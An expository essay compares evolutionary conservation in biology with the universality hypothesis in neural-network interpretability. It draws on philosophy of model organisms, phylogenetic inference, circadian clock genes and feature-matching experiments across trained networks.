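# Evolutionary Conservation in Biology and Universality Across Trained Neural Networks

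## Model organisms, trained networks and the universality hypothesis

Extrapolation is the inference that what holds in a studied system also holds in an unstudied one. Biologists extrapolate when they work out how a gene acts in one laboratory strain of fruit fly and draw conclusions about beetles, mice or people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the computations inside trained neural networks, extrapolate when they take one network apart and expect to find the same parts in others. Neither group can examine every case, so both need a reason to think that the studied and unstudied cases are alike in the respect that matters. Common descent gives biologists such a reason. Interpretability researchers have the universality hypothesis, but it is an open question how far it is true and which extrapolations it would justify if it were.

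### The biological terms

A model organism is a species that biologists study intensively so that they can apply the findings to other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and in 2000 the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list for biomedical research: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a social amoeba and budding yeast. Most such species are cheap to keep and breed quickly. Laboratories have also bred out much of their natural variation so that they can repeat one another's results, but this uniformity can make the findings less applicable to other species.

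The philosophers of science Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli characterize any model organism by its target (which phenomena it represents) and its scope (how many species it represents them in). A finding about a neural network also needs a stated target and scope, and the scope is harder to determine.

Biologists distinguish several kinds of similarity between species. *Conservation* means that descendant species have kept a gene, part or mechanism from their common ancestor. Fish, frogs, birds and people all have a backbone because they inherited it from an early vertebrate. *Homology* is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, even if the trait's use has since changed. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous and have the same bones in the same order. *Convergence*, also called homoplasy, is similarity that evolved independently. Butterflies and birds both have wings, but their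 last common ancestor had none.

Two separately trained networks have no ancestor in common, so on this vocabulary any likeness between them is convergence. (It is different when developers make two networks by further training of the same earlier one.)

### What a trained network contains

A neural network consists of layers of units, usually called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The numbers that the neurons produce for a given input are the network's activations. The weights start out random. A training program then feeds the network examples, scores its outputs with a formula called the objective, and nudges every weight in the direction that improves the score. After many such steps, the network can label photographs or predict the next word of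 a text, although nobody has written down how it does so.

The training recipe consists of the developers' choices of architecture (the kinds of layers, their size and their connections), data, objective and optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A model family, such as Pythia or Qwen, is a set of networks that one developer releases with closely related recipes.

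Two networks trained the same way from different random seeds end up with different weights. Part of the difference is trivial, because reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes. Comparing neurons by their position in a layer is therefore useless, and researchers first have to work out which parts of the two networks correspond.

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their layers contain attention heads as well as ordinary neurons. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from those tokens to the current position. For instance, a head might copy information about the subject of a sentence to the position where the model predicts the verb.

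A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the example of curved edges in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A group of its neurons responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the same network, a car-detecting neuron combines features from earlier layers so that it responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

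Neurons and features often fail to line up. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, to cat legs and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and many of them search for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary:

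x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a strength of zero or more that depends on the input. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so only a few entries are active for any one input. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries of 24,576 entries to represent activations of 768 numbers in *Towards Universality*.

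Autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary's entries also depend on the autoencoder's training data.

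Activations alone can show that a component is active when, say, a car is in the picture, but not that the network uses the component to recognise cars. Researchers test this with interventions such as ablation. They remove or neutralise the component, for example by setting its activation to zero, and see what the network can no longer do.

Interpretability work is slow, and researchers who studied the same networks could check and build on earlier results. Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should be the field's model organism, its equivalent of *Drosophila melanogaster*. They want it to be open source, cheap to use and representative of many systems, with public training data, a repeatable training process and several copies trained from different seeds. The networks that researchers have mostly used, such as GPT-2 or a small transformer that does modular addition, meet only some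 of these conditions. "Model organism" also has a different meaning in AI safety, where it refers to a language model that researchers deliberately train to show an undesired or unnatural behaviour so that they can study it.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks might develop the same parts predates the name "universality hypothesis". In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four used the same slightly modified version of the network AlexNet and differed only in their random initial weights. Their first choice was the right label for between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images, but such similar accuracy did not show whether they classified images in the same way.

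For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activation had the highest correlation with its own across the validation images. A correlation of 1 means that two activations rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Some pairs came close to 1, but many neurons had no match above 0.5. The share without one was 17 per cent in the first layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth.

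Two networks can share a feature even when a neuron in one has no single counterpart in the other. Each network may devote a small group of neurons to the same range of patterns but divide that range differently, so that the groups correspond although the individual neurons do not. When the experimenters used several neurons in one network to predict a single neuron in the other, small groups were enough in the lower layers, averaging 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The predictions were poor in the three higher layers, for reasons the paper leaves open. Those layers may differ from network to network, or the prediction method may have been too weak. The experiment does establish that some features recur reliably when only the seed changes, while others do not.

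Olah and colleagues generalized this sort of observation in an essay that makes three claims about neural networks. The first two concern the existence of meaningful features and circuits, and the third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This goes well beyond what the 2015 experiment tested, because it covers circuits as well as features and is not limited to networks trained repeatedly in the same way. They call all three claims deliberately speculative and compare them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong.

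The evidence for the third claim was thin, and the essay calls it anecdotal. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors had turned up in several image classifiers with different architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, and seem to help find the edges of objects. Both kinds of detector also appeared in networks trained on the Places365 image collection instead of ImageNet. Two low-level visual features are weak support for a general claim, and the essay leaves open whether they are typical.

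Olah and colleagues also did not think that correlations of the 2015 kind could settle the matter. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated, because fur and dogs' bodies tend to appear together, but they would still be different features. They proposed a stricter test, which nobody had carried out as of 2020. Researchers would need to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

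The essay explains why universality matters through a comparison with biology. If every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins, it would make little sense to study cells in general, and biologists might study only the few species that mattered most to them. The same applies to networks, for which the essay sketches three possibilities. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of the visual features they observe across models. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". It may also be partly true, in which case some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others from scratch for each model.

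Most of the later argument is about that middle ground. It often relies on a distinction between strong universality, in which networks learn the same particular features and circuits, and weak universality, in which they only draw on a common family of algorithms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others.

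### Four questions in one

"Does it hold in other networks?" runs together at least four questions, and an answer to one of them does not answer the rest.

The least demanding test is whether a result holds across seeds, when the training recipe stays fixed and only the random choices change. A finding that fails this test is a fact about one training run. The four networks that Li and colleagues studied in 2015 provide evidence only on this question. They left other architectures, layer sizes and training data to future work.

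Small networks are easier to dissect, but the models whose safety worries people are large. Wang and colleagues ask whether the features and circuits of smaller models are present in larger ones, and what the larger models add to them. A circuit could appear in a small network under every random seed and still be missing from a large one that has room for a different solution. Sharkey and colleagues see a similar risk in the field's reliance on toy models, which may lead researchers to favor methods that fail in more realistic settings.

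Wang and colleagues tested universality across architectures by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a language model of similar size built on a quite different design, Mamba, and trained on the same text. They extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders and found the best-correlated Mamba feature for every Pythia feature. The correlations averaged 0.74. As baselines, they measured an average of 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed in their seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 therefore arises even with a single language model, and changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. This supports universality, as did a repeat of the comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer. However, Pythia-160M and this version of Mamba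 are small models, and the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single token.

Networks trained on different data may be the most likely to differ. InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs because ImageNet requires it to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and a network trained on photographs without dogs would have no use for such neurons. Curve detectors also appear in networks trained on Places365, which is some evidence that features recur across datasets, but nearly every photograph contains curves. Training data can differ even more, in language or between text and images, and Wang and colleagues list these differences as a separate dimension.

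In practice these dimensions are hard to vary separately. A Mamba model and a transformer cannot have identical initial weights, so every comparison of architectures is also a comparison of seeds, and two published models from different families may well differ in all four respects. A finding that holds in both has passed a hard test, but if it holds in only one, the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. A claim about a mechanism may also generalise only in part. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines which aspects of such a claim generalise and on what principles. It reports a case where developmental milestones during training were very consistent across seeds and highly correlated across models, with some differences in timing.

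Sharkey and colleagues point out that the vast majority of existing research concerns just three broad groups of models: convolutional image classifiers, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. Researchers have to extrapolate from these to any other kind of model.

A fly biologist who extrapolates to the mouse is in a better position, because she knows something about the mouse before she looks inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie hold that such background knowledge, for example of how closely two species are related, justifies the inference. The same entry notes that when scientists use deep networks as stand-ins for animals, the networks lack the shared evolutionary history that biologists use to judge how far a result should generalize. Separately trained networks also lack such a history with one another.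 If universality held for every seed, size, architecture and data set that anyone had compared, would that justify extending a finding to a network nobody has examined, as shared ancestry justifies extending one to another species?

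## Why shared ancestry justifies carrying a finding from one species to another

A biologist who finds a mechanism in flies may expect it in mice because the two share an ancestor that probably had the mechanism, and neither lineage is likely to have lost it since. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), set out this argument in detail and distinguish it from two other ways of applying a finding to a new species.

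### Three routes from one species to another

The simplest way to learn whether a finding holds in another species is to check that species. Molecular geneticists who have found a DNA sequence in one organism often search for it in others and test whether it does the same job. They use their work on the first organism to decide what to look for, but they infer nothing from it about the others, because they examine each one directly.

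A second way to extend a finding to other species relies on what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence. Biologists already know that the studied organism resembles a range of others in some broad or partial way, and they conclude that a more specific finding probably holds across the range too. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, by showing that the fibre's permeability to sodium and potassium ions rises and falls in turn. They worked mainly on the giant axon of the Atlantic squid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists chose this axon because its size made it easier to control the voltage across the membrane. Its size gave them no reason to think that squid nerves are typical.

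Earlier experiments had found that sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, mammalian hearts, algae and crustaceans. Hodgkin and Huxley took this to suggest that the basic mechanism might be the same in all these tissues, though its parameters might differ. Their argument does not depend on how the species are related.

The third route is phylogeny, the tree of descent that connects species. Here the justification for carrying a finding over is shared ancestry, rather than known similarities as in the squid case, although biologists often use both kinds of evidence together. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, which mapped genes onto the chromosomes of *Drosophila* in the early twentieth century, took its results to hold for moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several plants. Levy and Currie know of no detailed statement from the group about how far the results extended,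 and they think biologists often leave this vague because they are unsure how closely two species are related and how well a given trait has survived in each.

Levy and Currie contrast this with mathematical modelling. In 1926 Vito Volterra published equations for predator and prey populations to explain why predatory fish became relatively more common in the Adriatic when the First World War all but stopped fishing. He had chosen the model's features himself, so he could compare them with a real fishery and judge whether the resemblance was close enough. A fruit fly, by contrast, is a specimen. Although laboratories have modified it, most of its features existed before anyone studied it, and much about it remains unknown. A biologist therefore needs some independent reason to treat the fly as typical of a wider class.

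### Back to the ancestor and forward to the target

Levy and Currie illustrate phylogenetic inference with the colossal squid, which is almost impossible to study. The squid is the target of the inference rather than a model organism. It weighs around half a ton, lives in the deep sea and has the largest eyes and beak of any squid or octopus. Knowing its metabolic rate would help to show how much it eats and how it hunts, but nobody has a live specimen to measure.

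In 2010, the biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated the colossal squid's metabolic rate from measurements of smaller squid of several sizes in the same family, the Cranchiidae, and a general model of metabolism. Inferring a trait from relatives in this way takes two steps. First, a trait found widely in the family was probably present in the common ancestor. Second, the colossal squid probably still has that trait, because a lineage usually keeps traits that are deeply entrenched or that its ancestor had fairly recently. Rosa and Seibel concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in its waters, and that it probably floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it. The conclusion about hunting also depends on a comparison with fast-swimming predators, which is not an argument from ancestry, and Levy and Currie do not endorse that conclusion.

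The backward step is an inference to the best explanation. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reconstructs it as a comparison between independent evolution and common descent. If several species had evolved a trait independently, they would probably differ in it more than they do. Common descent limits the differences because evolution can only modify the ancestral form piece by piece, and each result has to be a viable organism. The forward step applies the same explanation to the target, so biologists need evidence that the target shares the ancestor.

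The ancestor is a common cause, the philosophical term for an earlier state of affairs that produced both of the things that resemble each other. Philosophers such as Elliott Sober have asked why anyone should expect similarities to have common causes, since they can also be coincidences. Levy and Currie answer that in biology, evolutionary theory justifies the expectation. Organisms pass on their traits with high fidelity, so lineages often keep a trait for many generations. Biologists therefore have a reason to expect similarity before they look at the target species.

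Levy and Currie also think it is usually safe to assume that the more basic a mechanism is to an organism's physiology or development, the less likely it is to change. If many other processes depend on a mechanism, most alterations to it will do harm, and natural selection will remove them. Biologists can therefore extrapolate some mechanisms, such as the circadian clock, over much greater evolutionary distances than they can body shape or diet. Another example is the pathway by which human cells make cholesterol. Baker's yeast has a biochemically similar pathway that produces ergosterol instead, and two yeast genes are homologous to the human gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme in the pathway. Researchers using yeast to study statins, drugs that inhibit this enzyme, found that the cells compensate by increasing the activity of many genes. Experiments on human cell cultures gave consistent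 results.

Levy and Currie claim that phylogenetic inference is unique to biology, or nearly so. They mention languages and other cultural products as possible exceptions, since researchers have applied similar techniques to them. People learn cultural products from one another, whereas separately trained neural networks inherit nothing from a common predecessor.

### How the warrant weakens with distance

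A simple calculation shows how the strength of the argument depends on time and rate of change. It is an illustration and does not describe any real trait. Suppose that a trait has two states, present and absent, and that a lineage switches from either state to the other at a constant rate m. Two lineages separated from their common ancestor a time t ago. The probability that one of them is now in the ancestor's state is

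p = (1 + exp(−2mt))/2

The two lineages match if both are in the ancestor's state or both are in the opposite state. The probability of a match is therefore

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + exp(−4mt))/2

When 4mt is 0.2, there is on average one switch for every ten pairs of lineages, and the probability of a match is about 0.91. A biologist who has seen the trait in one species therefore has good reason to expect it in the other. When 4mt is 2, there is on average one switch per pair, and the probability falls to about 0.57. With still more time it approaches 0.5, and knowing the state of one species no longer helps predict the state of the other. Some matches are convergences, in which both lineages have ended up in the state that the ancestor did not have. At 4mt = 2, these account for about 0.10 of the 0.57.

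The formula depends only on the product of m and t, so a slow-changing trait in a distant relative can be as good a guide as a fast-changing trait in a close one. This is why yeast can be informative about human cholesterol synthesis. Biologists can use other species to estimate dates of separation and rates of change. If the estimates are sound, biologists know roughly how far to trust an extrapolation before they make it.

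Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, show that the same kind of decay occurs far beyond the two-state case. The information that the present carries about the past shrinks exponentially towards zero over time in any process that has constant transition probabilities, can get from any state to any other, can stay in its current state, and has a next state that depends only on the current one. *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree* considers a hundred present-day species and a character for which a random guess about the ancestor would be right with probability 0.25. For an ancestor 100 million years back, even the best possible inference from all hundred species raises that probability by less than 0.0002.

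Some information about the past does survive indefinitely if no mutation occurs, because a population in which every member has a trait stays that way. Suppose a trait spread by chance and the whole population now has it. In Sober and Steel's model, this observation favours the hypothesis that every member had the trait at some much earlier time over the hypothesis that 5 per cent did, by a factor of at least 20, however long ago that was.

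The backward and forward steps also differ in reliability, a point that *Inferring ancestral sequences in taxon-rich phylogenies* (2010) traces to earlier work by Sober. If lineages often lose a trait and rarely regain it, its presence in a living species is strong evidence that the ancestor had it. But even if biologists were certain that the ancestor had the trait, they could not safely predict it in another descendant, whose lineage may well have lost it. The formula above does not capture this difference because it gives gain and loss the same rate.

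Studying several related species makes the inference back to their common ancestor more secure, but by less than their number suggests. Species that split recently share most of their history, so they do not provide independent evidence. Still, Sober and Steel point out that branching can offset the loss of information over time. A hundred living species may carry more information about a very old ancestor of them all than about a more recent ancestor of only two of them.

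What we can infer about the past from a trait also depends on why the trait spread. Sober and Steel compare several processes that could have given a trait to every member of a population. If selection favoured the trait, its presence today is weak evidence about the past, because the population would probably have acquired it anyway. The evidence is stronger if the trait spread by chance, and stronger still if it spread despite selection against it. The evidence is also stronger than in the chance case if selection favours whichever trait is already in the majority, which is similar to what happens with an entrenched mechanism.

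Sober and Steel trace the general idea to Darwin, who held that the fins shared by whales and fish are poor evidence that the two are closely related, because fins are useful to any animal that swims. A biologist could predict that an unstudied swimming animal has fins without knowing its ancestry, but she would need to know its ancestry to predict the bones inside them. A whale's flippers contain the bones of a mammal's forelimb, inherited from ancestors that walked on land.

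Real lineages also change at different speeds. If the two rates are m₁ and m₂, the exponent in the formula becomes −2(m₁ + m₂)t, so a fast-evolving species is a poor guide even to its near relatives. The research company Arcadia Science (2024) compared the proteins of 63 animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes with those of humans. The proteins were often more or less similar than neutral evolution (change without selection) would predict. Closeness on the tree is therefore not enough to decide which organism to study, and biologists do better to estimate the distance for the genes that interest them.

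### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists use a model organism because they can learn only so much from the target species directly. But to know that the model is suitable, they seem to need detailed knowledge of the target, which would make the model unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel (not the Steel who co-wrote with Sober) calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

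Shared ancestry partly avoids the circular reasoning involved in carrying a finding from one species to another. Biologists can establish that two species are related using evidence from fossils, anatomy or DNA that is unrelated to the trait in question, then infer that the target species has the trait without having looked for it there. The reasoning becomes circular again if they insist on first confirming that the target has kept the trait, since that would mean observing it directly.

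Steel does not think relatedness alone is enough to justify extrapolation. He describes a strategy of simple induction, in which researchers assume that a finding carries over to related species unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this strategy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they are unaware of any differences. Trott also doubts that conservation helps much in extrapolating responses to a new drug. Evolution may have conserved the drug's target, but it did not conserve a response to a compound that no ancestor had encountered.

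*Models and mechanisms* argues that any account of extrapolation from animals must explain how extrapolation can be justified when the model and the target differ in ways that affect the outcome, and how researchers can establish that a model is suitable from limited information about the target. The proposed solution, which Steel also defends, is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each stage of the mechanism in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter. A late stage is especially useful to compare if every earlier difference must show up in it. For example, if the mechanism runs from A through B and C to D, and the earlier stages can affect the outcome only through D, researchers can compare D without examining B and C.

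Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. It causes cancer in rats, but experiments had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it get cancer more often, but a trial to test whether it is the cause would be unethical. Rats and mice share the same last common ancestor with humans, so ancestry could not show which rodent was the better model for humans. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of its metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. A product of the poison also bound to DNA at particular sites in rat liver cells, and these cells had unusually many mutations of a type also found in cultured human cells. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

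The contrast is not absolute, since other studies have reported that aflatoxin causes cancer in infant mice. Still, the example shows how biologists can learn something about a model's suitability without already knowing the answer in humans. They leave much of the human mechanism unexamined, and they expect that part to resemble the rat's partly because rats and humans inherited much of the same biochemistry.

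A similar mechanism does not guarantee a similar outcome for the whole organism. A second mechanism may cancel or alter the effect of the one researchers have studied, which *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls masking. Something like this happened with compactin, the first statin, which inhibited HMG-CoA reductase very well in mammalian cell cultures but had virtually no effect on blood cholesterol in rats. Akira Endo and his colleagues discovered that the rats' livers produced more of the enzyme, which cancelled the drug's effect. In dogs and monkeys, compactin lowered cholesterol substantially. Because the argument from ancestry can rarely rule out masking, it is stronger for the parts of a mechanism than for what an intervention will do to the animal.

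### Biased samples and horizontal gene transfer

In 1997 Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argued that biologists' preference for model organisms that are easy to experiment on favours species without complex life cycles or certain kinds of flexible development. Levy and Currie accept that this is a problem and say that it limits how far the findings extend. If the specimens come from an unusual group of organisms, the results will apply only to some lineages.

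Many of the classic species are unusual. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, report that fruit flies and the roundworm *C. elegans* often have genes whose sequences differ greatly from those of their mammalian counterparts. In the terms of the illustration, m is high for these genes. A biologist can still argue from ancestry by restricting the claim to slower-changing traits or by adding a species from another branch.

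Horizontal gene transfer is more damaging, because bacteria can acquire genes from organisms other than their parents, including distant relatives. Two closely related bacteria may then differ in a gene that one of them acquired recently, while two distantly related bacteria share it. Where such transfer is common, each gene still has a history of copying, but the species' family tree is no longer a reliable guide to that history. Some microbiologists argue that this undermines generalizations from *E. coli* to other single-celled organisms, and Levy and Currie agree that it is a serious challenge. They say that horizontal transfer does not occur in multicellular creatures, though their argument only needs it to be rare there.

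### Whether research practice creates scope

Ankeny and Leonelli agree that assumptions about shared ancestry are essential to research on model organisms, but they deny that ancestry alone explains how these organisms work as models. In their view, researchers assume that findings from an organism apply to many other species, then build up the resources that make this assumption credible. Before biologists had detailed genome sequences, much of the supposed conservation was a working assumption. Later findings sometimes confirmed it, as when biologists discovered in 1983 that certain DNA sequences in fruit flies also occur across the animal kingdom.

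The history of thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, supports Ankeny and Leonelli's point that an organism's standing as a model depends on more than its place in the evolutionary tree. A few botanists promoted it from the 1940s, but funders preferred crops, and chemicals that produced mutations in other species had little effect on it. In 1986 researchers found that they could insert genes by spraying the plant with a modified bacterium. Government funding followed, and by 2000 an international project had mapped the plant's genome. Its relationship to wheat and maize had stayed the same, but its plausibility had increased. Ankeny and Leonelli use that term for how far a research community accepts an organism as a model and can fit it into existing knowledge and methods.

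Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda note that this account takes model organisms to be models in the full sense, which other philosophers dispute. A more important limit for the question of warrant, which Ankeny and Leonelli acknowledge, is that researchers can find a model plausible before there is much evidence for it. Plausibility explains why laboratories invest in a species, but community acceptance does not make it more likely that wheat has a mechanism found in *Arabidopsis*.

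The resources a research community builds can nevertheless strengthen the case for carrying a finding to another species, because they let researchers check whether a mechanism is conserved instead of assuming it. After biologists identified genes that control programmed cell death in *C. elegans*, others found corresponding genes in more complex species, including humans. Each comparison directly checks one species, and together the comparisons provide evidence about how slowly the mechanism changes. To extend the result to an unchecked species, biologists still have to argue from descent or another known similarity.

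## How well findings have carried over between species

Biologists have checked many of their extrapolations by examining the second species directly, so we can ask how often the argument from ancestry is right, and about what. One well-studied case is the circadian clock, the internal timer that keeps sleep, body temperature and many other functions on a cycle of about 24 hours. Levy and Currie cite it as a mechanism that biologists can extrapolate over great evolutionary distances. Bechtel (2009), in *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms*, followed the research from fruit flies to mammals and back, and found that biologists had correctly extrapolated most of the clock's parts but were wrong about what some of them do.

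### The clock in flies and mammals

Adult fruit flies emerge from the pupa around dawn, even if the pupae develop entirely in the dark. In 1971 Konopka and Benzer exposed flies to chemicals that cause mutations and looked for offspring that emerged at the wrong times. They found one mutant with a short cycle, one with a long cycle and one with no cycle. All three mutations lay at the same place on the X chromosome, in a gene they named *period*.

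To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, then builds the protein from that copy. In 1990 Hardin, Hall and Rosbash reported that the amounts of *period* RNA and of its protein, PER, both rise and fall once a day, with the protein peaking about eight hours after the RNA. They proposed a feedback loop. The cell makes PER outside the nucleus, and as PER accumulates, it moves into the nucleus and stops the cell from copying the *period* gene. The existing PER then breaks down without being replaced, so copying resumes and the cycle repeats.

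Nobody knew what delayed PER's entry into the nucleus, or how PER switched off its own gene when it cannot attach to DNA. A second fly gene, *timeless*, which researchers identified in 1994, explained the delay. Its protein, TIM, binds to PER, and the two enter the nucleus as a pair. Researchers supposed that PER switches off *period* by disabling another protein that normally switches it on. They found a stretch of DNA next to *period* where such an activator could attach, but not the activator itself.

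Vitaterna and colleagues found a mouse mutation that lengthened the daily cycle and, in animals with two copies, abolished the cycle after two weeks. In 1997 the same laboratory isolated the gene, *Clock*, whose protein looked like the kind of activator that fly researchers were missing. Another group identified the protein's partner, BMAL1, and showed that the mammalian pair attaches to the activator site of the fly's *period* gene. Fly researchers then found a counterpart of *Clock* in flies, which switches on both *period* and *timeless*, and evidence of a counterpart of *Bmal1*.

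Meanwhile, other groups had found *period* in mice and humans. The mouse protein is about 44 per cent identical to the fly's. Mammals have three versions of the gene. A mouse keeps its rhythm if it loses any one of them, but loses its rhythm if it lacks both of the first two.

The fourth part, *timeless*, was harder to match. Mammals have a similar gene whose protein can bind to PER, but the amount of this protein does not rise and fall in constant light or constant darkness. Light also increases it, whereas in flies light reduces the *timeless* protein, TIM.

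This difference pointed to a larger one in how light resets the clock when the seasons change or a traveller crosses time zones. In flies, cryptochrome (CRY), a protein related to the blue-light receptors of plants, resets the clock by changing the amount of TIM. Mammals have two cryptochromes, and researchers at first assumed that these did the same job. Early evidence supported this, since both proteins occur in the retina and mice without CRY2 failed to adjust to light. But the experimenters had to explain away another result, which was that the same mice had longer cycles in total darkness, where a protein that only handled resetting should make no difference.

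In 1999, researchers showed that mice lacking both cryptochromes have no rhythm in constant darkness. Another experiment showed that both human cryptochromes inhibit the CLOCK–BMAL1 pair. Mammalian cryptochromes are therefore part of the oscillator itself, and they pair with PER as TIM does in flies.

Researchers still had to find out what resets the clock in mammals, so they looked at another light-sensitive protein, melanopsin, which had first been found in the pigment cells of a frog. In 2000 its discoverers reported it in the inner retina of mammals, and in 2002 Hannibal found it in the nerve cells that connect the retina to the brain's main clock. Mice without melanopsin adjust their clocks to light less well, and mice that also lack rods and cones, the eye's ordinary light receptors, do not adjust them at all.

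| Job in the clock | Fruit fly | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the *period* gene | CLOCK and a counterpart of BMAL1 | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Pair with PER to switch it off | TIM | CRY1 and CRY2 |
| Reset the clock by light | CRY | Melanopsin, along with rods and cones |

A part can be conserved between species while its function changes. Flies and mammals both have cryptochromes, and the proteins are homologous and belong to the circadian clock in both, but they do different jobs. A biologist extrapolating from the fly would have been right that mammals have cryptochromes but wrong about what they do.

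Bechtel nevertheless defends the assumption of conservation because it was so productive. Researchers used it to decide which genes to look for, and when a match was imperfect, they could investigate what now performed the original role and what had happened to the part that used to perform it. This is a good argument for using conservation to guide experiments, but a weaker one for relying on it without them, because researchers discovered each change of role only by studying mammals directly.

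### The wrong counterpart

When Bechtel wrote, researchers had not settled whether the mammalian relative of the fly gene *timeless* still had a role in the clock. In 2003, Barnes and colleagues had found that suppressing this relative in slices of the mouse brain's clock region made the rhythm disappear. They concluded that it was the functional counterpart of the fly gene, and took this as further evidence that the clock is highly conserved.

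Comparisons of gene sequences have since weakened that conclusion. Flies have two related genes, *timeless* and *timeless-2*, and only *timeless* belongs to the core clock. Engelen, Janssens and colleagues explain in *Mammalian TIMELESS Is Involved in Period Determination and DNA Damage-Dependent Phase Advancing* (2013) that the single mammalian gene is closer to *timeless-2*, whose relatives in yeast and worms help keep chromosomes intact. Researchers had mistaken a gene similar to *timeless* for its direct counterpart.

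Yeast turned out to be a better guide than flies to the human Timeless gene, even though flies are much more closely related to humans. Success depended on comparing genes that descended from the same ancestral gene. *Crystal structure of the N-terminal domain of human Timeless* traces the discovery of the human protein's role in copying DNA to work on its yeast counterpart. Current research, such as *Two fork protection complexes at the replication fork play distinct roles*, treats the protein as part of a complex that regulates how fast cells copy their DNA.

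The mammalian protein may also influence timekeeping. When Engelen and colleagues reduced its level in mouse cells, the daily cycle shortened from 23.6 hours to 22.7, and human cells showed a similar change. But the cells still kept time, unlike the brain slices of 2003, and deleting the gene in mice couldn't settle the protein's role because the embryos die. *The Chronological Trigger*, a review of clock genes in development, notes that descriptions of the mammalian clock usually leave this protein out.

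### Human genes in yeast cells

The clock is a single case, so it cannot show how often genes keep their functions. *Partly human yeast show a common ancestor's lasting legacy* (2015), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes an experiment in which a team at the university tested several hundred genes. The team chose genes that baker's yeast needs to grow and that have exactly one counterpart in humans. They disabled or removed each yeast gene, supplied the human gene in its place, and checked whether the yeast could grow.

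The human and yeast lineages separated about a billion years ago, and their matched proteins are on average 32 per cent identical. Even so, 176 of the 414 human genes tested, or 43 per cent, could replace the matching yeast gene. Including results that other laboratories had already published raised the share to 47 per cent.

Sequence similarity was a poor guide to which human genes would work in yeast. It helped for pairs of genes that were more than 50 per cent or less than 20 per cent identical, but most pairs lay in between. UT Austin reports that the best predictor was the gene's module, a group of genes that work together on a task. Genes in the same module tended to succeed or fail together. In the pathway that makes cholesterol in humans and ergosterol in yeast, 17 of 19 human genes worked. The team also tested 13 human genes from three other modules, two that help start the copying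 of DNA and one that helps proteins fold, and none of them worked.

The team also built a classifier that used module membership, gene length and other properties to predict whether a gene could replace its yeast counterpart. Given one gene that could and one that could not, it ranked the replaceable gene higher about 83 per cent of the time.

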